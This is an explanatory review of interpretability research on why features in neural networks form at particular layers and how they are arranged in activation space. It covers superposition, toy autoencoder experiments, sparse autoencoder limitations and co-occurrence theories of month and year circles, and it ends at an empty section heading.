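# Why features form in particular layers and what determines their arrangement in activation space

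## Features, layers and the two unanswered questions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the input, such as whether a text is in French, which month it mentions, or how long the current line is so far. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the activations and the network's weights how the network arrives at its output. They have found that many properties of the input correspond to directions, or to simple curved shapes, in the space of activations. They have no general theory of why a property appears at one layer and not another, or of why the directions and shapes are arranged as they are relative to one another.

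### How a transformer builds up its activations

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's *residual stream*, a running vector that keeps the same number of dimensions from the first layer to the last. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update from the running vector, usually after rescaling it to a standard length, and adds the update to the vector. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the result into a score for every possible next token.

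Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A layer's *activation space* is the vector space that contains its activations, with one dimension for each number in the activation vector. Networks have different numbers of layers, so researchers often give a layer's *relative depth*, which is 0.5 for both layer 6 of 12 and layer 40 of 80.

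A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations and that a researcher can read out or change there. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that features combine in about the simplest way possible. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write it like this for an input x:

h(x) ≈ Σ ρ_j(x) w_j

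Here h(x) is the activation vector, w_j is the direction of feature j, and ρ_j(x) is how strongly that feature is present. For a French sentence about a dog, the sum would contain a lot of the French and dog directions and little or none of most others. Some properties need more than one direction. For example, a continuous quantity such as the year can vary along a curve or surface in activation space, called a *representation manifold*.

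In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. This causes *interference*, meaning that a readout of one feature also includes part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own. If two directions of length one have an inner product of 0.2, reading the first feature along its own direction gives ρ_1 + 0.2ρ_2 instead of ρ_1.

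The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Shi and colleagues know of no trained network for which anyone has measured how many features from a stated list can be recovered per dimension.

### Why this layer?

Why does a feature become detectable and usable at one layer, rather than earlier or later? A feature is detectable if a simple readout can recover it, and usable if later layers act on it, so that changing it changes the output. A feature can be detectable without being usable, since the residual stream may contain information that no later layer depends on.

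The formula above describes one layer at a time, so it doesn't explain why a feature forms in a particular layer. It seems obvious that a network must first represent whatever the feature is computed from. For example, it cannot represent the sum of two numbers before it has represented the numbers. This sets the earliest layer at which a feature could form, but doesn't explain why it wouldn't form five layers later. The answer may also change during training, because of *feature migration*, a shift in the layer at which a feature is most detectable.

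A layer number alone can also mislead. Shi and colleagues describe a test of whether the model Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word. From layer 18 onward, the test finds nothing at the word itself because the information has moved to the last token of the prompt. Anyone who tested only at the word would wrongly conclude that the feature had disappeared.

### Why this direction?

The other question is what fixes a feature's direction and its angles to other features. Part of it has no interesting answer.

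If we apply any rotation Q of the activation space to every running vector, we can change the weights so that the nonlinear step inside each layer receives exactly the same numbers as before. Every matrix that reads from the residual stream must undo the rotation, and every matrix that writes to it must apply the rotation. A reading matrix W becomes WQᵀ, and since QᵀQ is the identity, WQᵀ(Qh) = Wh. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation, states that the same rotation must run through the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix. Rotation does not interfere with the common form of the rescaling step, RMSNorm, because, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains, RMSNorm divides a vector by its norm, which a rotation does not alter. An alternative, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out one direction, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*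 (2026) describes how to rewrite a network that uses it so that the argument still holds.

So the *absolute* direction of a feature makes no difference to what the network computes. If the French direction lies mostly along coordinate 712, no fact about French will explain why. In practice, individual coordinates are special, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute to the optimiser in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. It also makes no difference to the computation which coordinates respond to which features. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features lie along two coordinates. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate responds to both features, but the features are still orthogonal.

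A rotation does not change *feature geometry*, the relative arrangement of features. This can mean the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them, or the shape that activations trace as a property varies. For a set of vectors, the *Gram matrix*, the table of all their pairwise inner products, determines the arrangement up to rotation and reflection.

Without normalisation, one could also change the angles between vectors and compensate in the weights. An appendix to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that any invertible matrix could then replace Q, including one that shears the space. With RMSNorm this fails, because a shear stretches some vectors more than others and the division by length no longer cancels. The argument then needs an orthogonal matrix, which preserves angles. Relative geometry therefore matters to the function of these models, partly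 because of RMSNorm's rescaling step.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that the need to read features does not determine the angles between them. They distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. In their example, the network represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. The readout vector (1, −1) gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, and (0, 1) does the reverse, so both readouts are perfect. One feature's readout vector must have near-zero overlap with the *other* feature's representation vector.

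Garg and colleagues construct an arrangement in which all the representation vectors are nearly parallel and each is nearly orthogonal to its own readout vector, yet a linear readout still recovers every sparse combination of features to within a small error. This arrangement is impossible if both kinds of vector must have a length close to one. Since many arrangements allow accurate linear readout, something other than readability must determine which one forms.

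Limited space alone does not determine how features are arranged. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of different directions must add up to at least n(n − m)/m. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that minimum is 90,000, spread over roughly 100 million pairs. The typical inner product therefore need be no more than about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Crowding on this scale explains slight overlaps everywhere, but not why a handful of related features overlap strongly and in a definite order. Shi and colleagues make the general point that such bounds limit the possible arrangements but do not predict which one training selects.

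Researchers have therefore looked for causes beyond capacity. The small autoencoders in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the report behind most current theory, arrange independent features in regular polygons and solids. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that this picture is incomplete for realistic data, in which features are correlated. On their view, the statistics of the data explain much of the arrangement. Other candidates are the calculations the network performs, inference from context, and accidents of training such as the random initial weights. Several of these causes may combine to produce a single shape.

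### What the instruments can miss

All the evidence on both questions comes through a few instruments, and each has blind spots that matter here.

A *linear probe* is a linear function that researchers fit to activations to predict a property of the input. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but it does not show whether the network uses the information or what shape the representation has. For example, probes can pick out each of the twelve months whether the months lie on a circle or are all equally far from one another.

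Low accuracy is ambiguous as well. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two independent features share one dimension, and the activation is the first minus the second. A linear readout explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A readout that sets negative values to zero, as networks commonly do, explains almost 95 per cent if each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs.

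*Principal components* are the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in decreasing order. Researchers usually look at a shape by plotting the vectors along the first two or three. Such a plot leaves out directions with little variation, which the network may use, and its appearance depends on which inputs the researcher chose. Published plots are also a selective sample, since people tend to publish the ones that show a recognizable shape. The team that found weekdays and months on circles looked through about 2,000 groups of directions in the model Mistral 7B and found only those two clearly interesting. The Gram matrix doesn't discard any directions, but one can compute it only for vectors that one has already found. It also doesn't show how often two features occur together, which matters because a large overlap does little harm between features that never do.

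A *sparse autoencoder* is a model trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. It finds candidate vectors without a list of properties to look for, but its training objective can favor dictionaries that don't match the underlying features. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with two underlying features, where a random dictionary of 1,000 entries scored better on the objective than the best dictionary of two. They also describe an entry for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short" because a separate entry for that word represented its first letter instead.

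The most serious defect of sparse autoencoders for studying feature geometry is how they handle curves. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a dictionary can sometimes capture the subspace containing a curve with a compact group of entries. Otherwise it tiles the curve with local detectors, which either divide it into nearly separate pieces ("shattering") or cover it many times over ("dilution"). Shi and colleagues report that the results in Llama-3.1-8B point to dilution, and that on the curve for years, most of the dictionaries contained some entries that respond to a decade and others that respond to a final digit. Someone reading these entries one at a time would not discover the curve. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, concludes that dictionaries of directions remain useful for taking activations apart,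 provided one keeps this limitation in mind.

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder with one shared dictionary for several layers or training checkpoints, which lets researchers follow the same feature across them. Many of its entries have substantial weight at most layers. This result fits two readings: a single feature may be spread over all of those layers, or one layer may produce the feature and later layers amplify it. The question of which layer a feature forms at has a clear answer only on the second reading. Comparisons between versions of a model also call for caution. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which all the entries exclusive to one version disappeared when the researchers changed how the training penalty combined the two versions' vectors.

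### Why a list of features is not enough

Suppose a dictionary had none of these defects. It would describe every feature in plain words and record exactly when and how strongly each one is active. Could someone else rebuild a working activation space from that description?

They would have to choose where to place the vectors. If superposition alone determined the arrangement, any set of nearly orthogonal directions would do, so they might pick directions at random. Every feature in the copy would then be active on the right inputs. But the original network places the weekdays on a circle in calendar order, with Monday closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, and the copy would lose that order because every weekday would be nearly orthogonal to every other. The list of features left out this information, and a network that relied on it could not run on the copy.

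Adding the dictionary's matrix of directions to the list would repair the copy, as would adding the network's weights, but neither would explain anything. Adding only the overlaps between all pairs of features would also be enough to repair the copy, but the table of those overlaps is the Gram matrix, which is what we need to explain.

The argument has a gap, because the network may not use the information that an arrangement carries. GPT-2 small has clean circles for weekdays and months, yet Shi and colleagues note that it answers only 8 of 49 weekday arithmetic questions correctly, and that nobody tested whether its circles affect its answers. The circles might be a by-product of how the words occur in text, in which case their order would need a different explanation.

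In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list feature geometry among the things that dictionary methods leave unexplained. They also ask whether superposition comes from pressure on capacity or from incidental effects of training, and whether it is a true description of trained models or merely a useful one. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues reviewed the field's open questions and judged the question of causes partly answered, because both causes operate in small models but nobody has measured how much each contributes in a large one. They left open the question of whether superposition is a true description.

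### What would count as an explanation

Researchers can easily explain a shape after seeing it. A circle of months is consistent with the order of the calendar, with modular arithmetic and with the statistics of seasonal words, so finding the circle doesn't favor any of these explanations. Researchers would have much stronger evidence for an explanation if they used it to correctly predict the layer where a feature forms, or the angles between features, from something they measured without looking at the activations.

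The other test is to intervene on the supposed cause. If correlations in the data determine the angles between features, then a network trained on data with altered correlations should have different angles. If the length of a calculation determines the layer where a feature forms, then adding a step to the calculation should move the feature to a later layer.

This differs from the most common intervention in the field, which is to change a feature in a trained network and observe the output. Shi and colleagues rank that test fifth on a six-level scale of evidence about features, just below an account that predicts results it was not fitted to. The test can show that the network uses a feature, but adding the French direction to the residual stream may well produce French text regardless of why that direction lies where it does.

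## Small autoencoders: how capacity, sparsity and correlation arrange features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a layer with fewer numbers than the input has. Researchers can train one on artificial data where they choose every feature and how often it occurs, so they know exactly what has to fit into the smaller layer. A team from Harvard and the AI company Anthropic trained many such networks for *Toy Models of Superposition*.

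### The basic model

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the *sparsity*, so at S = 0.9 each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs. In the basic version the features occur independently of one another. The network has a matrix W with m rows, where m is less than n, and it computes

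h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column W_i is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional layer h. The network reads features back out with the same vectors, adds an adjustable offset b_i (the bias) to each result, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where the *importance* I_i is the weight given to errors on feature i.

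The matrix WᵀW is the Gram matrix of the feature vectors. Before the bias and ReLU are applied, the output for a feature is therefore its value times the squared length of its vector, plus interference from every other feature present.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The team adapted an older result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

Σ_i I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_j · W_i)²

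The first sum shrinks as the lengths of the feature vectors approach one. The second grows with every overlap between feature vectors, whether positive or negative. The best solution gives each of the m most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always present. As sparsity increased, the model began to store extra features in pairs that point in opposite directions, starting with the less important ones. At high sparsity, it stored all features in superposition.

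Opposite pairs work because the ReLU removes negative interference. If only one member of a pair is present, the readout of the other is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. The pair fails only when both members are present and partly cancel. Sparsity makes that rare, since each member is present with probability 1 − S and both are present with probability (1 − S)².

### Why the changes are abrupt

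The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1. The network can drop the second feature, with W = (1, 0), or store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1).

If it drops the second feature, the best it can do is always output that feature's average, p/2. The remaining error is the feature's variance, at a cost of I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores both, it makes an error only when both are present, and the error on each is then the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the cost is (1 + I)p²/6. The opposite pair is cheaper when

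p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For two equally important features, the pair is better if each feature is present in less than 57 per cent of inputs. If the second feature is a tenth as important, the threshold drops to 16 per cent. So features are more likely to be represented if they are rarer or more important.

At the threshold, the better position for the second vector jumps from 0 to −1. The team trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and found the same kind of sharp boundary. They call this a phase change. Each of the two arrangements has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement switches where the curves cross.

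### The pentagon

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes how a small network arranged five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important perpendicular directions and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the four most important formed two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, all five formed a pentagon.

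In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each vector is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. The inner products are cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, and the biases are zero, its own readout is 1, its neighbours' readouts are 0.31 each, and the other two are −0.81 each. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero but leaves the neighbours' false readouts of 0.31.

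A bias of −0.31 would remove those as well, but it would also lower the correct readout from 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors can make up the difference. With a squared length of 1.25 and a bias of −0.25, the first feature's readout is 1 again, its neighbours' readouts are 0.14, and the far two are still zero. However, any feature with a value below 0.2 now gets a readout of zero. Averaged over values between 0 and 1, the total squared error still drops from 0.064 with no bias to 0.018. The trained pentagons also have a slight negative bias, and their vectors don't lie exactly on the unit circle.

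Two opposite pairs would store four features without error (as long as only one is present at a time) but would lose the fifth. The error would be 1/3 whenever the fifth feature is present, or 0.067 on average over five equally common features, so the pentagon is better for very sparse data. Each feature in a pentagon overlaps with four others, while a feature in a pair overlaps with only one. This difference matters for denser data, so the pairs appear first as sparsity increases.

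The team also started from a pentagon of equal features and made one of them progressively rarer. The other four vectors moved towards it, and the pentagon stretched smoothly. When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed to two pairs of opposite vectors, with the rare feature at zero. Gradient descent (the usual training method, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error) did not easily move a network from one arrangement to another, so the team had to train each network several times and keep the best result. The data therefore determine which arrangement is best, but not always which one a particular run reaches. Random initial weights can also make features share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own.

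### Fractions of a dimension

To study larger networks, the team defined the *dimensionality* of a feature, which is roughly the share of a dimension it has to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. Each feature in the pentagon scores 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5, as expected for five features in two dimensions. A feature with its own dimension scores 1.

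They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The average dimensionality stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity rather than declining smoothly as sparsity increased. Individual features clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 (four features forming a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 1/2 (an opposite pair), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (eight features forming a square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted). The networks had divided their 30 dimensions into small subspaces at right angles to one another, each holding one of these shapes.

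"Toy Models of Superposition" compares the loss to the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. If the represented features have vectors of length one and the biases are zero, only the interference term can vary, and it acts as a kind of repulsion between points on a sphere. The comparison also helps explain why some shapes are missing. Five charges on an ordinary sphere settle into a triangular bipyramid, with a triangle around the middle and a point at each end. In the networks, this appears as three features that each get 2/3 of a dimension and two that each get 1/2, because the triangle and the opposite pair lie in separate subspaces and don't interfere.

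In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) turned these observations into a theorem about the m × m matrix WWᵀ. Its eigenvectors are the directions it stretches without rotating, and its eigenvalues are the amounts of stretching. In their illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair along a third axis. The eigenvalue is 3/2 for the plane and 2 for the axis, which in each case is the number of features per dimension. They prove that when the toy model's features use up all the capacity, each feature lies within the space spanned by the eigenvectors of a single eigenvalue. They use this result to classify all the geometric figures that the earlier team found.

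The theorem classifies the possible figures but doesn't determine which features end up in the same one. If all features are independent and equally common, nothing about them could determine this, because exchanging any two leaves the data unchanged. *Toy Models* also describes its regular figures as seeming "too elegant to be true" and considers it likely that they are partly peculiar to the model. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) points out that the earlier experiments used unlimited training data, so they covered only networks that cannot overfit.

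### What correlation changes

Some of the 2022 experiments used correlated features, making certain features always occur together and others never do so. With two pairs of co-occurring features in two dimensions, the members of each pair became perpendicular, so they didn't interfere when both were present. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, which let the ReLU remove all the interference. In a larger network with two groups of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions, the directions within each group were almost perpendicular, and the overlaps were between groups.

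When there was too little room for this, the network placed co-occurring features side by side instead. Three pairs in two dimensions, for example, formed a hexagon with each feature next to its partner. If the features were also common, the network merged each pair into a single vector that represented their sum and discarded the difference between them. Principal components analysis would do the same, since the sum varies more than the difference. The team suggested that superposition and principal components are complementary strategies, with sparsity pushing towards superposition and correlation towards principal components.

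In language models, many features with related meanings overlap strongly. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of antonyms, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, in two Llama models. They compared the angles between the directions with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on the same scales. Scales that correlated in the survey tended to have overlapping directions in the models. If the 32 directions were orthogonal, any three principal components would account for about 9 per cent of their variance, but the first three accounted for over 45 per cent in the smaller model and over 33 per cent in the larger one. Pushing a word's representation along one direction also changed the model's ratings of that word on other scales, and the changes were larger for scales whose directions overlapped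 more with the first.

The researchers constructed these directions themselves, so the result doesn't show that the models use exactly these features. It also doesn't identify a cause. But it is hard to reconcile with an account in which every overlap is unwanted and training keeps it as small and harmless as possible.

### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues explain how overlaps can be useful. They use the same autoencoder but give it correlated data. The output for feature i, written out in full, is

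x′_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i)

The sum over the other features, or interference, can carry information, although it is usually treated as noise. Suppose two words always occur together and the network has one dimension, in which both words have the vector 1/√2. Each readout is then half the first word's value plus half the second's. Since the two values are equal, both readouts are exactly right, and half of each comes from interference.

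The general argument starts with a network that has no ReLU and with features measured relative to their averages. The best choice of WᵀW is then the projection onto the top m principal components of the data. Suppose the data vary in only m directions. The projection leaves such data unchanged, so every readout is exact:

x_i = ‖W_i‖² x_i + (interference on i)

It follows that the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖W_i‖²)x_i. Short vectors are enough because the correlated features supply whatever is missing.

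*Weight decay*, a common training technique that penalises the sum of the squared weights, pushes training towards arrangements that follow the correlations, because they have smaller squared weights. A network that stores n features separately and filters out the interference needs vectors with a length of about one, so its squared weights sum to about n. For a projection onto m dimensions, the sum is exactly m, because it equals the trace of WᵀW and a projection has m eigenvalues of one and the rest zero. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 for separate storage and 200 for the projection. The average squared length in the projection is therefore 0.02, so a typical word contributes about 2 per cent of its own readout.

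These two solutions are idealised extremes. Real text varies in far more than 200 directions, so a projection leaves errors, such as weak readings for absent words. A network can combine the two strategies. Correlated words reinforce one another, and the ReLU and a negative bias remove the false readings that remain. Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete mathematical account of when each strategy dominates.

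### Twelve features on a circle

Their first experiment used artificial data with twelve features, one for each month. For each sample, they picked a point near one of twelve positions on a circle, then switched each feature on at random, with a higher chance for features close to the point. Neighbouring months therefore often occurred together, and opposite months seldom did. They trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU and varied the number of dimensions.

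The linear network always learned the top principal components, which arrange the months in a circle. The ReLU network produced the same circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it switched to opposite pairs, like the 2022 networks. Six is the fewest dimensions that let twelve features form opposite pairs with a separate dimension for each pair. With twelve dimensions, the features became orthogonal and the circle disappeared.

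This experiment supports both accounts, because the geometry changed with the number of dimensions while the correlations in the data stayed the same. Correlations shaped the arrangement when there were few dimensions, and filtering became the better strategy once every pair could have its own dimension. When the circular correlations were replaced with ones based on a figure of eight and on a sphere, the ReLU network's Gram matrix again resembled the linear network's in two and three dimensions and diverged from it in higher dimensions. As predicted, the low-dimensional geometry changed with the correlations.

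### Words from Wikipedia

To get realistic correlations between features, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding prepositions and other very common words such as "the". Each sample records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, ignoring their order and how often they appear. This "bag of words" approach produced about 1.6 million training samples. Each word is a feature, so the true features are known, and their correlations come from real text.

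With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, as the argument about squared weights predicts. The researchers judged this from two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, which is designed to keep near neighbours together. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters. The researchers did not measure how strong the clustering was with a single number, so the evidence that it weakened and returned is mostly visual.

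A word can also be in the right cluster without being recoverable. At 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger science group, even though the network reconstructed many of them poorly. It had placed them according to the words they appear with, without storing enough to tell whether a particular word was present. A language model may therefore have a meaningful cluster without representing each member accurately.

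The months formed a circle too. In the text, January occurs more often near February and December than near August, and the first two principal components of the twelve month features, computed directly from the text, already give a circle in calendar order. The twelve vectors that a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions had learned gave the same circle. "Christmas" lay in the direction of December and "summer" in the direction of the summer months. (A separate theory uses Fourier analysis to predict such shapes from word co-occurrence.)

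For example, when "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network gave it a readout of 0.2, where 1 would be correct. Words such as "December" raised the readout when present, and in 81 per cent of the validation samples containing "Christmas", the other words improved the reconstruction. If all twelve months were present without "Christmas", their contributions nearly cancelled. "Beatles" was a more extreme case. Its readout was near zero when it appeared alone, but the network reconstructed it fairly well in real passages, where the band members' surnames and other related words usually accompany it. The negative bias and the ReLU stopped those words from producing a false "Beatles" when it was absent.

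These comparisons between a word alone and the same word in context are better evidence than another test in the paper. Prieto and colleagues say a feature is in *linear superposition* if its vector overlaps with at least one other and a linear readout can recover it to within a chosen error. The months easily meet this definition, since a linear readout explains 98 per cent of their variance. But a word with a dimension almost to itself would also meet it, because any overlap counts. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words met the definition with a threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout, which leaves more than half the vocabulary in neither group. The count doesn't show how many of the 522 depend on other words to be recovered.

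In the experiments, different groups of words also lost their structure at different numbers of dimensions. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became nearly orthogonal while the less common Roman numerals still formed an ordered shape. Frequent words get their own dimensions first because errors on them add more to the total loss. With more text in each sample, which strengthens the shared patterns, a linear readout could reproduce more of the network's output.

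It is uncertain whether the same mechanism produces the circles in language models. The researchers repeated the main results with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and with a two-layer transformer. But the transformer's task was still to reproduce a bag of words, because it predicted which words had appeared so far, while a language model predicts the next token. In the autoencoder, the month circle also fades when there is enough room. Language models have thousands of dimensions, and months are common words, so the explanation requires either that these models are crowded enough for the circle to persist or that weight decay preserves it. Crowding is hard to measure because, as Shi and colleagues note, a trained network's features are usually unknown and researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights. Prieto and colleagues themselves show that circles can also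 form without any correlations in the input when a calculation requires them.

### Writing and reading with different vectors

In all these autoencoders, the same vector writes a feature into the smaller layer and reads it out. Transformers have no such restriction. Garg and colleagues dropped it and asked how many dimensions a layer needs if a linear readout must recover all n features, to within a fixed error, from any input with at most k of them present.

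They proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough, and that the minimum is not much smaller, since it grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(n/k). The number of features can therefore be exponential in the number of dimensions, but doubling k, the number of features present at once, roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. A more elaborate nonlinear method of recovery needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions. They also proved that adding a bias and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU to each linear readout helps little.

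Nearly orthogonal vectors achieve this, and so do the nearly parallel vectors of Garg and colleagues, which are simple to construct. Take nearly orthogonal unit vectors c_1, …, c_n, u and v. Let c_i + 3u be the writing vector of feature i and c_i + 3v its reading vector. Because u, v and the c_i barely overlap, the reading vector of feature i picks up about 1 from feature i and almost nothing from the others. But all the writing vectors share the large component 3u, so any two of them have a cosine of about 0.9, or an angle of about 26 degrees. A feature's writing and reading vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. A larger multiple than 3 makes both effects as extreme as one likes.

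The trick depends on long vectors, here about 3.2 in length. Garg and colleagues proved that if no writing or reading vector is longer than one, and the error is small, then each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly orthogonal. So the common claim that unrelated features are orthogonal requires a limit on vector length, in addition to linear representation and linear readout. Weight decay might supply that limit in practice.

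Prieto and colleagues' vectors are short and yet overlap strongly, which is compatible with this result because the two papers have different standards for successful recovery. Garg and colleagues require an accurate readout for every sparse combination of features, including one in which "Christmas" is the only word. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder only has to do well on combinations that occur in Wikipedia, where "Christmas" rarely appears without related words, and it outputs 0.2 for "Christmas" alone. Short vectors can overlap strongly because the data leave out most of the combinations in which the overlap would cause errors. One could test this explanation by looking for strongly overlapping features in a language model and checking whether the model represents them less accurately in unusual contexts.

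### A given list of features and a single layer

Small autoencoders can isolate causes of feature geometry because they leave out almost everything else. Their features are the entries of the input, chosen before training, so the experiments cannot explain why a network would represent months or sports. The loss also assigns a fixed value to each feature. In a language model, a feature has value only if later layers can use it to improve the prediction, which may depend on what other features the network already has.

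The autoencoders also don't compute anything new from their features. The 2022 team did train one small network that could compute the absolute values of its inputs in superposition, but it too had only one hidden layer. Every feature that such a network represents must be in that layer. The experiments can therefore test explanations of why features lie at particular angles, but not explanations of why a feature forms in one layer of a deep network rather than another.

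## Months, years and places: shapes predicted from word co-occurrence

Researchers find the same few shapes in many language models, although nobody specifies which features the models should store. Months and weekdays form circles, years form curved lines, and places form rough maps. A 2026 theory derives all three shapes from how often words appear near one another.

### Circles, curves and maps in language models

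In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places and historical events through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and fitted linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each event's date. The probes worked, but they did not show what shape the representations have.

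Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for shapes without choosing a property in advance. They grouped sparse autoencoder entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. They also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. The circle was usually in the second and third components because the first measured how strongly the whole group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

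A two-dimensional plot can also show two unrelated features. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. For example, the latitude and longitude of places might vary independently, and different breeds of dog might never occur together. The weekday group ranked 9th, the month group 28th and the year group 15th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on a score that combines both tests.

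*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) replotted the same data in three dimensions, where the circles look less simple. The years in GPT-2 form an open curve that bends through all three dimensions, and the weekday and month loops in Mistral rise and fall along the third component.

GPT-2 has these circles even though it fails at calendar arithmetic, which suggests looking for their cause in the text.

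### From word counts to word vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one vector, whatever its context. Training pulls together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushes those of unrelated words apart, so the vectors depend only on how often pairs of words co-occur.

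Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear near each other. If the words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. The *normalised co-occurrence matrix* M* measures the departure from this:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

An entry of M* is 0 if two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if they co-occur twice as often, and −2 if they never co-occur. For moderate departures from chance, the entry is close to the *pointwise mutual information*, log(P_ij / P_iP_j), which is 0.69 for words that co-occur twice as often as expected. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for words that never co-occur, whereas M* stays between −2 and 2.

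Levy and Goldberg connected word2vec to the matrix of pointwise mutual information in 2014, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts. Karkada, Simon, Bahri and DeWeese then showed in 2025 that training such a model approximately minimises

‖WWᵀ − M*‖²

Each row of W is one word's vector, so the entries of the Gram matrix WWᵀ are the inner products of pairs of word vectors. Training brings these inner products as close as it can to the corresponding entries of M*.

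With d dimensions, WWᵀ has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, and none of them can be negative. The best approximation therefore keeps the d largest positive eigenvalues of M* and drops the rest. If φ is an eigenvector of length one with eigenvalue λ, then one coordinate of word i is

√λ φ(i)

Each leading eigenvector of M* becomes one coordinate of the embedding, up to a rotation of the whole space. The larger its eigenvalue, the more the words differ along that coordinate.

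The number of dimensions therefore matters differently here than in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, whose month circle faded once they had enough dimensions. A word embedding model is trained to reproduce overlaps between words, so extra dimensions only let the Gram matrix match M* more closely. If language models resemble word embedding models in this respect, their circles don't require a shortage of dimensions. Next-token prediction is a different task from either, but *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* argues that concepts also emerge there as principal components of the training data's statistics.

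### Why the calendar becomes a circle

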